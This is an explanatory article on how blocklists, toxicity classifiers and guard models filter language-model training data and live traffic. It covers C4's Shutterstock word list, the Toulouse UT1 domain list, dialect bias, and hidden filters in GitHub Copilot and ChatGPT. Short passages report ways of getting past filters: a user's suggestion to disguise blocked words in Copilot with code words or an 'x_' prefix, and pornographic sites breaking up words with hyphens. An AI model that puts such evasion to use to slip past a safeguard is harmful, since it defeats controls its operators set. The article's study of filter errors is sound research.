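# Who builds blocklists and content classifiers for language models, and what their designs assume

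## What blocklists and classifiers do in a language model, and who makes them

A language model is a computer program that learns statistical patterns from a very large amount of text, mostly copied from the web, and uses them to produce new text. Chatbots such as ChatGPT run on language models. Developers use filters to select the text a model learns from, score its output in tests, and control what users can send to it or receive from it.

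Most filters are either blocklists or classifiers. A blocklist is a fixed list of words or web addresses, and the system removes or stops any text that matches an entry. If the list contains "bastard", the system blocks a page about the medieval king William the Bastard as well as insults. A classifier is a trained model that gives a text a label or a score. Its makers collect labelled examples, a learning program finds the features that tend to go with each label, and the classifier looks for those features in new text. It might give "you are an idiot" a score of 0.83 on a scale from 0 to 1.

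To use a score, someone must choose a threshold, the score above which a text counts as harmful. A threshold of 0.7 blocks the comment about the idiot, but a threshold of 0.9 lets it through. When a filter flags a harmless text, the error is called a false positive. For example, Markov, Zhang and colleagues (2023) report in *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* that early versions of OpenAI's moderation classifier rated the words "black women" as hateful with high confidence.

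### Training text, test scores and live traffic

The earliest filter a developer can apply is a pretraining filter, a blocklist or classifier that removes text before the developer trains the model on it. Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025), in *What Are They Filtering Out?*, read 55 technical reports on English language models and found eight strategies for keeping harmful content out. Some developers used word lists or lists of banned websites. Others used classifiers for abusive language, or quality classifiers, which keep web text resembling a chosen sample of good text. The makers of the BLOOM model instead held hackathons where language researchers picked the websites to collect. For ten models, including GPT-4, Claude and DeepSeek-V3, the reports mention no filtering for harm, so outsiders can't tell from them what the developers removed, if anything.

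Developers also use classifiers to evaluate finished models. They have the model write thousands of texts, run a classifier over them, and report how many scored above the threshold. Developers have often used the same tool for filtering and evaluation. *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 241 papers that use or study Perspective API, Google's free service for scoring comments, and counted 29 that used it to filter training text and 61 that used it to evaluate language models. If a classifier used for both wrongly treats some way of speaking as abusive, it removes that speech from the training text and then marks a model down for producing it, so the evaluation can't reveal the mistake.

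Developers also screen live traffic, meaning users' prompts and the model's replies. They increasingly do this with a guard model, a language model trained to judge whether a prompt or reply is unsafe. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (Qwen Team, 2025) describes a typical one from Alibaba. Qwen3Guard reads the conversation and a written policy, then returns a label (safe, controversial or unsafe) and a category of harm. A second version checks a reply while the chatbot is still writing it, so that the operator can stop it partway. The team trained the model on pairs such as "How to make a bomb" (unsafe) and "How to make a cake" (safe) so that it would not learn to flag prompts just for containing "make".

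A user whose live request is wrongly blocked sees a refusal and can complain, but people aren't notified when a pretraining filter drops their web page.

### Why most of what a filter removes can be harmless

Suppose a developer has 10,000 documents, of which 1% are harmful. A filter catches 90% of the harmful ones and wrongly flags 5% of the rest. It flags 90 harmful documents and 495 harmless ones (5% of 9,900), so about 85% of what it removes is harmless. Harmless documents outnumber harmful ones by 99 to 1, so wrongly flagging even 5% of them produces more flags than there are harmful documents.

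If anything, 1% is too high. Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues (2026), in *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation*, had native speakers label 540,000 tweets from a single day in 2022 and estimated that 0.29% were hateful. Of the prompts Markov and colleagues sampled at OpenAI, 0.04% involved self-harm. Test sets contain a much larger share of harmful text. *NaijaHate* (2024), a study of Nigerian Twitter, estimates that 0.16% of real tweets are hateful, compared with 31% of the examples in English hate speech datasets. Here is how the same imaginary filter, with the same two error rates, would perform on 10,000 texts from different places.

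| Share of texts that are harmful | Harmful texts flagged | Harmless texts flagged | Harmless share of everything flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31% (English hate speech datasets) | 2,790 | 345 | 11% |
| 1% (the example above) | 90 | 495 | 85% |
| 0.29% (tweets) | 26 | 499 | 95% |
| 0.04% (self-harm in prompts) | 4 | 500 | 99% |

So the same filter can be right nearly nine times out of ten on a test set and one time in twenty on real tweets. Tonneau and colleagues tested classifiers in eight languages and found no threshold that caught most of the hate without also flagging a lot of harmless text. The scores were still useful for sorting, since about half of the hateful tweets were in the top 3.2% of scores, where human reviewers could look first. That works for a platform with moderators, but it is hardly practical for the billions of pages in a training set.

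These errors are a problem because they are often not random. Losing 5% of the harmless pages at random would matter little, since the web has plenty more.

Suppose 2,000 of the 10,000 documents are in one dialect, 1% of them are harmful, as in the rest of the collection, and the filter's false positive rate is 10% for the dialect instead of 5%. The filter now removes 18 harmful and 198 harmless documents in the dialect, so about 92% of the dialect text it removes is harmless. The dialect loses 10.8% of its documents, while everyone else loses 5.9%. The filter still catches only 90% of the harmful documents in the dialect, the same as before. The harmless share of all removals rises from 85% to 87%, which a developer checking only the total would probably dismiss as noise. The dialect's share of the training text falls only from 20% to about 19%, but in live traffic the same error rate would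 block one in ten harmless messages in the dialect.

Doubling is a realistic figure. The best-known case is African American English, the rule-governed variety of English used by many Black Americans. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) cites earlier research in which classifiers were up to twice as likely to label tweets in this dialect offensive. Sabadin, Harding and Kingston, who wrote the paper, have ties to a company that builds moderation systems. Gaps can be wider, and *Not Safe for All* (2026), an audit of filters for image generators, found one that over-blocked harmless prompts in Chicano English by 28 percentage points. Real dialects also make up much less than a fifth of training text. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) reports that African American English makes up 0.007% to 0.18% of documents in major datasets. That is at most 18 documents in 10,000, so a filter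 could delete them all without a visible change in any overall statistic.

### Who makes the filters

Many kinds of organisations and people make blocklists and classifiers. Companies reuse tools from older jobs, as Google's researchers did when they cleaned training text with a list of rude words from the stock-photo company Shutterstock. AI laboratories such as OpenAI, Meta and Alibaba train their own classifiers and guard models. Universities also build them, sometimes with a business partner. *ExpGuard* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026), from the South Korean university KAIST and the online bank KakaoBank, presents a guard model for finance, medicine and law. Industry bodies write shared definitions, such as the list of hazards that the non-profit MLCommons publishes and Meta adopted for its guard model. State bodies can make filtering compulsory, as in China, where providers must keep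 keyword lists. Some lists maintained by a single volunteer, such as a website catalogue from Toulouse, are later used far from where they began. Paid annotators label the examples, making thousands of small judgements under instructions that someone else wrote.

Several of these groups usually contribute to a single product. The ExpGuard team took technical terms from Wikipedia and had OpenAI's GPT-4o write harmful prompts around them. It based its harm categories partly on the MLCommons list and got its training labels from models made by Anthropic, Google and Alibaba. With so many sources, it is not obvious whose idea of harm the product reflects.

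### Reading the assumptions off a design

Harm, toxicity and quality are harder to measure than height because people agree less about what they are. In *Measurement and Fairness*, Jacobs and Wallach (2019) borrow a way of handling such ideas from the social sciences. They separate what one wants to measure from the stand-in one actually measures, and argue that much of the unfairness in computer systems comes from the gap between the two. One of their examples is a model that US health systems used to pick patients for extra care. It was meant to find the patients with the greatest needs, but it used the cost of care as a stand-in for need. Black patients had cost less in the past than other patients with the same needs because they had less access to care, so the model passed many of them over.

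Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, apply this to language models, using text that demeans social groups as their example. The starting point is a broad concept that covers everything anyone might mean by "demeaning". Someone then narrows it to a defined construct by specifying which groups and which patterns count, such as equating a group with an animal or a disease. Finally, someone builds an instrument to produce the numbers, such as a classifier or a set of guidelines for annotators. Keeping the steps separate helps people see which step they disagree about. If the patterns leave out slurs, for example, the problem is in the construct, and a better classifier won't fix it. The separation also lets people with no technical training join the argument about the definition. According to Jacobs (2021), in *Measurement as governance in and for responsible AI*, many of the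 value judgements that builders leave unstated are made in that definition.

Many filters come without a written explanation of what they are meant to detect. A bare word list, for example, contains only the words to match. A reader can still infer a filter's assumptions from five choices: the unit it judges, how it defines harm, the source of its labels, its threshold, and which type of error its makers treat as worse.

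A filter can judge words, websites, sentences or whole conversations. Anyone who filters by word assumes that a word means much the same wherever it appears. Choi and colleagues give the counterexample of "haircut", which in finance means a cut in an asset's stated value to allow for risk, so a request for ways to hide large haircuts may be a request for help with fraud. Sabadin and colleagues tested a multilingual word list and found that it flagged 53% of harmless English sentences chosen to resemble hate and missed 61% of hateful ones that contained no slurs or swearing. In Arabic, where the list matched little, the corresponding figures were 4% and 100%. A whole sentence can also be ambiguous. "Don't tell your mum about our chats" is sinister if it comes from a strange adult but sweet if it comes from a sibling planning a surprise present, and only the wider conversation shows which it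 is. However, a filter that judges conversations has to process much more private talk.

Developers usually define harmful content with a harm taxonomy, the list of categories a classifier is built to detect. OpenAI's 2023 classifier had five main categories: sexual content, hate, violence, self-harm and harassment. Qwen3Guard has nine, including copyright violation and "Politically Sensitive Topics", which covers deliberate falsehoods about government actions and historical events. OpenAI's classifier was not built to detect false claims about governments.

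Wallach and colleagues point out that sociolinguists, members of the targeted group and cheap online workers would each bring something different to labelling. Increasingly, the labels come from other models. The Qwen Team had several Qwen models vote and checked the result against a small set labelled by people. The ExpGuard team kept an example only when at least two of three models chose the same category, which removed 4.8% of its specialist examples. This makes the data more consistent but drops ambiguous cases that a filter will later encounter.

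To check labels, researchers ask how far two judges agree, and raw agreement flatters them when harm is rare. Two annotators who each mark 10 texts in 100 as harmful, completely at random, will still agree on about 82 of them. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. Moons and Vandervieren (2025), in *Measuring agreement among several raters*, give the formula as

κ = (Po − Pe) / (1 − Pe)

where Po is the agreement observed and Pe is the agreement expected by chance. If the two annotators agree on 94 texts, kappa is (0.94 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.67. A value of 1 is perfect agreement, 0 is chance level, and a negative value is worse than chance. The judges don't have to be human. Chance and Chang (2026), in *Policy Over Purpose*, compared moderation systems and general chatbots with community annotators on reclaimed slurs, which members of a targeted group use among themselves without hostile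 meaning, and got kappas between −0.10 and 0.30.

A classifier's threshold determines how much doubt is enough to block a text. Qwen3Guard, for example, lets the operator count "controversial" texts as unsafe (strict mode) or as safe (loose mode). On one public test set of prompts, the largest version scores 91.4 out of 100 in strict mode and 76.0 in loose mode. On another, it scores 68.9 in strict mode and 82.8 in loose mode. The people who labelled the two sets evidently drew the line in different places, so neither mode suits both. Qwen3Guard's headline average uses whichever mode did better on each test, which an operator can't do with live traffic. With a later OpenAI classifier, the user supplies the taxonomy, the definitions and the thresholds, according to OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025).

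The makers of a filter also have to choose which kind of mistake they would rather accept. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (2026) calls a guard sound if it blocks every forbidden output and permissive if it passes every permitted one, so a guard that blocks everything is sound and one that passes everything is permissive. Real filters fall between these extremes, and their error rates show which one they are closer to. In the English tests by Sabadin and colleagues, a guard model called PolyGuard missed under 1% of the hateful sentences and flagged 61% of the harmless look-alikes. The largest Qwen3Guard missed 9% and flagged 26%. Both were working outside their intended job, which is judging requests to a chatbot. PolyGuard ranked a hateful sentence above a harmless one 87% of the time and Qwen3Guard did so 84% of the time, so most of the difference in their error rates comes from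 where each sets its threshold for flagging.

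## Two borrowed lists that filter training data: Shutterstock's words and Toulouse's websites

A blocklist gives no score, so its users have no threshold to choose. Its effect depends on which entries it contains and what happens to a text that matches one. Several of the best-known public collections of training text rely on lists made for quite different purposes. Shutterstock wrote one to keep rude words out of a photo search box. A computing specialist at a French university maintains the other, which schools use to block pornographic websites.

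### From a photo search box to C4

Shutterstock's *Our List of Dirty, Naughty, Obscene, and Otherwise Bad Words* dates from 2012. The company uses it to filter recommendations and autocomplete suggestions in its image search. In the README, Shutterstock says it chooses entries by asking, "What wouldn't we want to suggest that people look at?" It admits that the answer varies with culture, language and place, and that in the end it has to guess. Anyone can propose words, and the company particularly invites additions in languages other than English. The list has versions for 27 languages, including Klingon.

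Shutterstock lets anyone reuse the list for free with credit, and Google researchers led by Colin Raffel used it to build the Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus, or C4, the training text for a language model called T5. They started with the April 2019 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. They removed lines that did not end in a punctuation mark, pages with fewer than five sentences, and pages that a language detector rated less than 99% likely to be English. To remove offensive language, they also dropped every page that contained a word from Shutterstock's list. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021) describes these steps and cites a WIRED report by Tom Simonite for the list's origin in search suggestions.

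C4 deleted any page that contained even one word from Shutterstock's list, which includes "sex" and "porn" as well as slurs. Shutterstock used the list to avoid suggesting those words to people who hadn't asked for them. A nurse could still search the site for "safe sex leaflet" to find a picture, but C4's rule would remove the leaflet itself from the training data. A list of words not to suggest is a poor guide to what a language model should learn from.

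The list also affected T5's vocabulary, the fixed set of pieces the model uses to split up text. The Google team derived that vocabulary from the cleaned text. Because the list had removed every page containing the word "sex", the word got no entry of its own, and T5 splits it into "s" and "ex".

### What the word list removed

Google published the scripts for building C4 but not the dataset itself, and running the scripts cost thousands of dollars. Dodge and colleagues, several of them at the non-profit Allen Institute for AI, released copies built with and without the word-list filter so that others could compare them.

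The April 2019 archive held 1.1 billion English pages. C4's other rules cut these to 395 million, and the word list then cut them to 365 million, removing 7.6% of the pages that had passed every other test. The list removed a much larger share of the text, 42 billion of 198 billion tokens (words and punctuation marks), or 21%, because the deleted pages were longer. They averaged about 1,400 tokens, compared with about 430 for the pages that stayed.

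A one-word rule tends to remove long texts more often than short ones, because they have more chances to contain a listed word. Suppose such a word turned up at random once in every 100,000 words. A 400-word page would have a 0.4% chance of containing it, and a 100,000-word novel 63%. The longest documents on the web are often books, court judgments and reports, which a developer would usually want to keep.

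Dodge and colleagues used a program to sort a random sample of 100,000 deleted pages into 50 clusters by their distinctive words. Sixteen clusters, with 31% of the pages, were largely sexual. Others dealt with medicine, law, politics, religion, gaming and the care of babies. Some of the remaining 69% of pages were in clusters of hate speech, which the list was supposed to catch. The clusters are also only a rough guide to single pages, because a program that sorts by vocabulary can put a pornographic story about a hospital with the medical pages.

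Dodge and colleagues then looked at pages that mention particular groups. They searched for 22 sets of identity terms (words that name a social group, such as "gay" or "Muslim") and calculated the pointwise mutual information between each term and deletion:

PMI = log [ P(term and deletion) / (P(term) × P(deletion)) ]

The value is zero when the list deletes pages with the term at the same rate as other pages. If it deleted them twice as often, at 15.2% instead of 7.6%, the value would be log 2. Words for sexual orientation had the highest values, well above those for race and ethnicity. They included "heterosexual", so the cause is probably the vocabulary that surrounds sexual orientation in general. For example, "same-sex marriage" contains a listed word, but a straight couple can write about their wedding without using any of this vocabulary.

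They also read a random sample of 50 deleted documents that mention "lesbian" and "gay", and judged 22% and 36% of them, respectively, to be non-offensive or non-sexual. Several of these were about same-sex marriage or dating. So most of the sample was the kind of page Google wanted to remove. With only 50 documents, the true figure for "gay" could easily be anywhere between a quarter and a half.

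In the audit's most quoted result, the word list had deleted 42% of the pages labelled African American English and 32% of those labelled Hispanic-aligned English, compared with 6.2% of White-aligned English pages and 7.2% of pages in a leftover category. Dodge and colleagues labelled the pages with a dialect detector that other researchers had trained on 60 million tweets. Those researchers used the tweets' locations and US census data on race and ethnicity to work out which words go with which population. The detector estimates the probability of each category for a text, and Dodge and colleagues gave every page its most probable label.

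In the finished C4 corpus, 0.07% of pages were labeled African American English and 97.8% were labeled White-aligned English. The deletion rates imply that African American English would have made up only about 0.11% of C4 without the list. The list removed a large share of those pages, but most of the scarcity must have other causes, such as C4's other rules or what people publish on the web.

These figures depend on the detector, which was trained on tweets and may misjudge web pages, where people write differently. The result may also be partly circular. Shutterstock's list includes a slur that many Black speakers have reclaimed. If training on tweets led the detector to associate this word with African American English, it would tend to give that label to pages that the list deletes, whoever wrote them. The gap between 42% and 6% is far too large to be chance, but some of it could come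 from the detector. Other researchers have since checked the detector's labels against human judgement.

The audit covers one edition of Common Crawl in one language and did not measure how much abuse the list missed. Dodge and colleagues expected models trained on C4 to work badly on text by and about minorities, but they did not test this by training models on C4 with and without the blocklist. They advised against using blocklists to build training sets from the web.

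### A list for schools

The makers of later collections mostly stopped searching the text of pages for bad words. Many now check the address instead, against a list that Fabrice Prigent keeps at the university Toulouse 1 Capitole, usually called UT1 after the university. UT1 is a set of lists, one for each type of website. The types include pornography, gambling, games, webmail, sites that help people cheat in exams, and radio stations ("to prevent radio listening"). A school might well want to block these during lessons.

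Prigent builds the adult list from his own additions, other databases, sites found by a search robot and suggestions from volunteers, whom he thanks by name. In January 2020 it had just under 2 million domains (a domain is the part of a web address that identifies the site). By the time it was used to filter a 2023 training set, it had about 4.5 million. It had grown by roughly 2,000 domains a day, far more than one person could look at. "Of course, mistakes may exist", Prigent writes, and he asks anyone who finds one to email him.

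In domain matching, a program takes the domain from a page's address and looks it up in the list. An entry usually covers everything below it, so an entry for blogs.example would also remove anna.blogs.example/recipes. The UT1 lists include single addresses as well as whole domains, so Prigent can list one bad page and leave the rest of its site alone. Still, wrongly listing a large site that hosts other people's writing would remove many acceptable pages.

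*Towards a Cleaner Document-Oriented Multilingual Crawled Corpus* (2022) describes an early use of the Toulouse list in language modelling. Abadji, Ortiz Suarez and colleagues at Inria, the French institute for computer science, were preparing a new edition of OSCAR, a collection of web text in many languages. They labelled pages that matched the adult list "adult" instead of deleting them, so users of the corpus could decide whether to keep them.

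Because the pages were still there, the team could check some of them. Of 52 million French documents, 32,870 were labelled "adult". The team read the first 100 of these and found that 77 were sexually explicit, though a number of those were educational. The other 23 were not, and two of them came from LGBT websites. Most of the 23 were from ordinary sites, and the team guesses that their addresses once belonged to pornographic sites and later changed hands. They also searched for Têtu, a French gay magazine, and found 1,063 of its pages labelled "adult", which is 3.2% of everything the list had flagged in French.

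The first 100 pages are not a random sample, and the list has grown since. Abadji and colleagues also concluded that the list probably misses a lot of pornography, because earlier research had found more in a previous version of OSCAR than the list was now flagging. They suggested that classifiers might do better.

### Scoring the address

Researchers in Abu Dhabi and Paris identified adult pages by their web addresses alone when they built RefinedWeb, the training text for the Falcon models. *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM* (Penedo, Malartic and colleagues, 2023) cites the audit of C4 as a reason not to search pages for bad words, and other research on bias as a reason not to use classifiers. It calls this approach "neutral filtering".

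They used ten UT1 categories with about 4.6 million entries in total, of which 98.9% are in the adult category and only 390 are in the category for hate and racism. This filtering removes much of the pornography from a collection, but a racist essay on an ordinary website will pass because the filter doesn't check the text of pages.

New pornographic sites appear all the time, so Penedo and colleagues added a second filter for sites that Prigent's list lacks. It looks for suspicious words in the address and treats them according to how severe they are. There are three word lists:

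- A "strict" word, such as "xvideos" or "groupsex", removes the page wherever it appears in the address, even inside a longer word or broken up by dots and hyphens.
- A "hard" word, such as "porn" or "orgy", removes the page if it appears as a whole word.
- "Soft" words, such as "sex", "webcam" and "escort", remove the page only if at least two of them appear.

Here is how the rules would treat some invented addresses.

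| Address | Match | Result |
|---|---|---|
| repairs.example/webcam | One soft word | Kept |
| webcam-escort.example | Two soft words | Removed |
| museum.example/roman-orgy-scenes | One hard word | Removed |
| clinic.example/youth-group-sex-education | One soft word and one strict word | Removed |

The clinic's page shows how the lists interact. Its address contains no hard words and only one soft word, "sex", which isn't enough by itself to remove the page. This rule allows for medical pages. But the strict rule ignores hyphens, because pornographic sites sometimes break up words to get past filters. Without its hyphens, the address contains "groupsex", so the strict rule removes the page.

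Penedo and colleagues tried to prevent such accidents. They kept "ass" off the strict list because it is part of "Massachusetts", and they required two soft words so that a single match would not remove a medical or legal page. They picked the words by reading samples of the data, using ToxicBERT, a classifier that scores text for toxicity, as a guide. The classifier therefore had some influence on the "neutral" filter, though people made the final choice.

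They also checked the UT1 list for sites that didn't belong. They ran it on 832 million pages, of which 6.04 million (0.73%) matched, and inspected by hand every site with more than 4,000 matching pages. They took the blogging platforms and pop culture news sites they found off the list. These numbered fewer than 100 but accounted for a significant part of what the list had been removing.

This is an efficient way to find the mistakes that remove the most text, but it can't find the small ones. Each inspected site had more than 4,000 of the 6.04 million matches, so at most about 1,500 of the 4.6 million entries can have been inspected. A site with as many flagged pages as Têtu had in the French sample would have gone unchecked, as would a youth group's website with 50 pages.

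Penedo later led the work on FineWeb, a 15-trillion-token collection from the AI company Hugging Face. Its first round of filtering, described in *The FineWeb Datasets* (Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues, 2024), combined the same address blocklist with a language detector and rules against repetitive or garbled text. Small test models trained on the filtered text did better than models trained on unfiltered text. The experiment tested all these filters together, so it doesn't show how much the blocklist contributed, if anything.

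Nobody seems to have audited what the UT1 list removes, as Dodge and colleagues did for Shutterstock's. The hundred French pages are the closest thing. *Is Protective DNS Blocking the Wild West?* (2025), a study of free security blocklists, tried Toulouse's malware list on real internet traffic but deliberately left out lists of adult sites. There is a little more evidence about what address filters miss. *Can an Agent Debug a Web Corpus?* (2026) used an AI agent to look for faults in the Slovak part of FineWeb2, FineWeb's multilingual successor, and found several groups of adult spam pages even though the address filter had already been applied to that text.

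### Why developers still use lists

Lists take very little computation to use. A developer can check an address before processing the page, without special hardware. In *FLUX* (Gowtham, Rupesh and colleagues, 2026), a simple classifier based on short runs of words took 30 minutes to label 100 billion tokens, while a small neural network took 1,290 minutes. The simple classifier is fast enough that saving computation alone is no longer much of a reason to use a list, at least for developers who already have a suitable classifier.

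Anyone can also open a list and read it. Abadji and colleagues could test for Têtu by searching for its address, and a wrong entry takes a moment to delete. To correct a classifier that mistakes gay magazines for pornography, its makers would have to collect new examples and retrain it, which could make other results worse. A list also gives the same answer every time until someone edits it. Prigent updates his two or three times a week, so a developer who wants others to be able to repeat the work has to save the version used.

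*Negative words can be harmful*, a researcher's blog post about word lists, says such lists are convenient for filtering trillions of tokens but advises readers to stop using Shutterstock's, which it calls outdated. Shutterstock's list does look neglected. In spring 2025, the project's catalogue entry on Ecosyste.ms, *List of Dirty, Naughty, Obscene, and Otherwise Bad Words*, showed 102 open issues and no changes since August 2024. *LDNOOBW V2*, a successor by other people, describes the original as no longer maintained. Its creators pooled more than 50,000 words in 75 languages from online lists, and they ask native speakers to review the result.

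C4 stayed in use for years, and every corpus that included it inherited its gaps. Meta used it to train the first Llama model. The Allen Institute for AI, where several of the auditors worked, included it in *Dolma* (2024), whose documentation acknowledges that such filters select text by "inherently ideological" criteria.

Developers now seem to be abandoning the word list as a rule for deleting pages. The FineWeb team matched C4's results on a test of common sense using C4's rules about punctuation, length and leftover website code, without the word list. Gowtham and colleagues included the list in one version of their filters, then dropped it. Their final version kept 16% more text and scored slightly higher on tests (45.5 against 44.2). They also made other changes, most importantly cutting bad lines out of pages they would previously have deleted, so dropping the list can't explain all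 of the difference.

Address lists are still common. *GneissWeb* (2025) starts from FineWeb and so inherits its blocklist. *FineWeb2* (2025) applies the same kind of blocklist to pages in every other language. For Olmo 3, its model from late 2025, the Allen Institute used the lists from RefinedWeb and FineWeb to remove pages with banned words in their addresses. According to *Olmo 3* (2025), this removed 2.3 billion documents, or 0.9% of the total. Gowtham and colleagues use both the UT1 list and three lists of address words. In their test, the UT1 list was applied first and accounted for nearly four fifths of the removals, but that was only 0.26% of the text.

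*Octen-WebGR* (2026) describes a search model that answers queries with web addresses from memory, and gives a rare estimate of how much such filtering reduces accuracy. Before releasing a table of the addresses the model can return, its developers removed 5.3 million of them, or 2.6%, mostly because they were on the UT1 adult list. They estimate that this would lower the share of queries whose first answer is correct from 59.6% to 58.7%. Some of the lost answers are presumably pornographic sites that people were looking for.

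The developers of ELMOD, a German model small enough to run on a phone, use the UT1 list to filter web addresses and also search the text for rude words. Under the rule described in *From Data to Device* (2026), which differs from C4's, they remove a page only if its proportion of rude words is high enough, so a single swear word doesn't exclude a long article.

Researchers have also used Shutterstock's list as a measuring tool. *Getting Your Indices in a Row* (2025) describes a search engine for the training text of Apertus, a Swiss open model, and uses the list's words as queries to measure how much obscene language the text contains. Other researchers have compared what the list flags with what guard models flag. If someone searching the Apertus text finds a medical page that contains the word "sex", they can read it and move on without removing it from the text.

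## Hidden word lists in finished products: GitHub Copilot and ChatGPT

Anyone can read Shutterstock's or Toulouse's list. Companies also build blocklists into finished products to check what users type and what they get back, but they rarely publish these lists. An outside researcher found one in GitHub Copilot in 2021, and ChatGPT users discovered another in late 2024 by typing people's names.

### Copilot's 1,170 words

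GitHub, which Microsoft owns, is a website where programmers store and share code. Its assistant, Copilot, sends the code around the programmer's cursor to a language model as a prompt, then displays the code the model predicts will come next. The programmer can accept this suggestion or keep typing.

Brendan Dolan-Gavitt, a computer scientist at New York University, found that Copilot contained a list of 1,170 words, which it used to block both prompts and suggestions. According to NYU's *Banned*, the list included offensive terms but also "Israel", "Palestine", "communist", "liberal" and "socialist".

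GitHub stored the list as hashes, so anyone who opens the file sees codes instead of words. A hash function always turns the same word into the same code, and it can't easily be reversed. To check a word, a program hashes it and looks for the result in the list. This is weak protection for ordinary words, because someone can hash a whole dictionary and see which words produce a code on the list.

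Dolan-Gavitt called the list "not a very sophisticated approach" and thought some entries were there more to avoid embarrassment than to shield users from offensive text. He doubted that regulation was behind it. China, by contrast, requires providers to keep keyword lists. He guessed that, altruism aside, no company wants to be the subject of the next viral thread about AI going wrong.

The political words fit that reading. "Palestine" isn't rude, but a model trained on web text might complete a comment about Palestine with something hateful, and a screenshot of that would spread. Blocking the word prevents this without improving the model, but it also stops suggestions in a geography quiz for schools. Blocking "liberal" affects programmers who use it to describe software that accepts badly formatted input.

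Blocking slurs is easier to defend. Programmers don't want Copilot to suggest a slur as a variable name, and Copilot can check a suggestion against a word list in the fraction of a second before showing it.

For the other words, an ugly suggestion brings GitHub bad publicity, while a missing one means a few seconds of extra typing for the programmer and has almost no effect on GitHub. If a company considers only its own interests, it will block a word at the slightest doubt, and its list will reflect what embarrasses the company more than what harms programmers.

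GitHub had already taken a word out of context in 2015, when it removed a user's entire project because the code contained "retard", which can also be a verb meaning to delay. Users who had made linked copies of the project lost access to them too. GitHub gave its reason only after the owner demanded one, as Techdirt's *Content Moderation Case Study* (2021) recounts.

### Code about gender

Programs that handle information about people often need a field for sex or gender. Hospital software, for example, needs one because the normal range for some blood tests differs between men and women.

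In *Copilot stops working on gender related subjects*, a thread on GitHub's discussion site, a user complained that Copilot stopped working on code containing words such as "gender" or "sex". The user called this a bug because it was unexpected and undocumented, and guessed that GitHub was embarrassed by what a model trained on biased data might write about gender. Someone who makes software for the fashion industry replied that age and gender are essential to that work and "entirely apolitical". Another user suggested avoiding the problem with code words or a prefix such as "x_".

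Disguising the word can cause new problems. If the hospital's database has a column named "gender", a program that looks up "x_gender" won't find it, and whoever maintains the program later has to work out what the odd name means.

In other online discussions, programmers reported trouble with "trans_", a common abbreviation for "transaction". Some had written plenty of code about gender and sexuality without difficulty, though at least one of them may have been using Copilot's chat window, a separate feature.

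It is hard to tell whether the word list caused a missing suggestion, because Copilot also withheld suggestions for other reasons. *A Transformer-Based Approach for Smart Invocation of Automatic Code Completion* (2024) describes the version from June 2022. That version made no suggestion when the prompt had fewer than 10 characters or, with a few exceptions, when the cursor was in the middle of a line. A small classifier then decided whether to request a suggestion, based partly on the programming language and the last character typed. It was least likely to request one in Markdown, a format mostly used for ordinary prose.

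A test in *GitHub Copilot seem hesitant?*, a data analyst's blog post, helps to separate these explanations. The analyst made a table of Canadian cities, with columns for facts such as population, income and the percentages of immigrants, university graduates, transgender people and data scientists, then had Copilot write a short function to look up each column. Copilot wrote the functions for population, age, income and university education correctly. For immigrants, it stopped in three places, each time where the next word should have been "immigrants" or the name of that column. The same thing happened with "transgender". Copilot had no trouble with data scientists, a group that Canadian censuses don't ask about, which counts against another explanation the analyst considered, that people study the immigrant and transgender columns less often.

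The functions are nearly identical until the column's name appears. A classifier that looks only at what comes before the cursor should have treated them alike, so the cause was more likely a filter on the suggestions. Both words were also in the table at the top of the file, and Copilot still wrote the other functions. But this was one person's test on one file, and it can't show whether the filter was the list from 2021.

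If the analyst is right about the cause, writing software about immigrants takes a little longer than writing software about data scientists. The blog post supports caution on divisive topics but raises the question of whether that caution will mean less AI help for projects that serve disadvantaged groups.

GitHub has publicly explained its filters only in general terms. In a January 2024 FAQ entry, it says that Copilot blocks offensive language in prompts and avoids "synthesizing suggestions in sensitive contexts". Sensitive contexts could well include gender, but programmers can't tell from this description which words trigger the filters.

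Salva gives GitHub's account of the process in *How GitHub Copilot handles data*. GitHub's servers check each prompt for hate speech, sexual content, violence and signs of self-harm, and for whether it relates to software. They check the model's reply in the same way, and cut it short or discard it if it fails. Because these checks run on GitHub's machines, users have no file like the one Dolan-Gavitt decoded.

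GitHub's *Application card* for inline suggestions, current in 2026, says that filters block "harmful or offensive content, or insecure code". It gives no list of words, so a programmer can't look up whether "gender" is still on one. It also warns that Copilot may repeat offensive terms from a proposed code change when helping to describe that change, so the filters don't completely ban certain words, at least in that feature. For Copilot's chat feature, GitHub says only that it "may include" content filtering "at times".

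### The names that stopped ChatGPT

In late November 2024, users noticed that ChatGPT could not write the name "David Mayer". According to a report in the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of AI failures, if users asked who he was, ChatGPT would begin an answer, then erase it and display "I'm unable to produce a response". *ChatGPT refuses to say one specific name* (Cuthbertson, 2024) reported that users then had to open a new chat to continue. 404 Media found that two law professors' names caused the same error, and that putting any of these names anywhere in a prompt could end the chat.

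Ars Technica's *Certain names make ChatGPT grind to a halt, and we know why* (2024) attributes the errors to a hard-coded filter between the model and the user. The names caused no problems in OpenAI's API, which other companies use to build products on its models. The programmer Simon Willison (2024), who linked to the Ars Technica article, also noted that only the consumer apps were affected. This suggests that the models themselves could write the names.

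Users found six names in all. Ars Technica, The New York Times' *Why Wouldn’t ChatGPT Say This Dead Professor’s Name?* (2024) and ZME Science reported what was known about possible reasons.

| Name | Who it belongs to | Known complaint or request |
|---|---|---|
| Brian Hood | Australian mayor | Threatened to sue over a false claim about bribery |
| Jonathan Turley | US law professor and Fox News commentator | Wrote about a false claim of sexual harassment; did not sue |
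| Guido Scorza | Italian data protection official | Said he had asked OpenAI to remove his data under EU privacy law |
| Jonathan Zittrain | Harvard law professor | Says he made no request |
| David Faber | US television news anchor | None reported |
| David Mayer | Many people | None reported; OpenAI called the block a mistake |

OpenAI first said ChatGPT may withhold information about people "to protect their privacy". It later said one of its tools had "mistakenly flagged" the name David Mayer, and removed that block. The company would not discuss individual cases. The other five names still stopped ChatGPT when The New York Times published its report that December.

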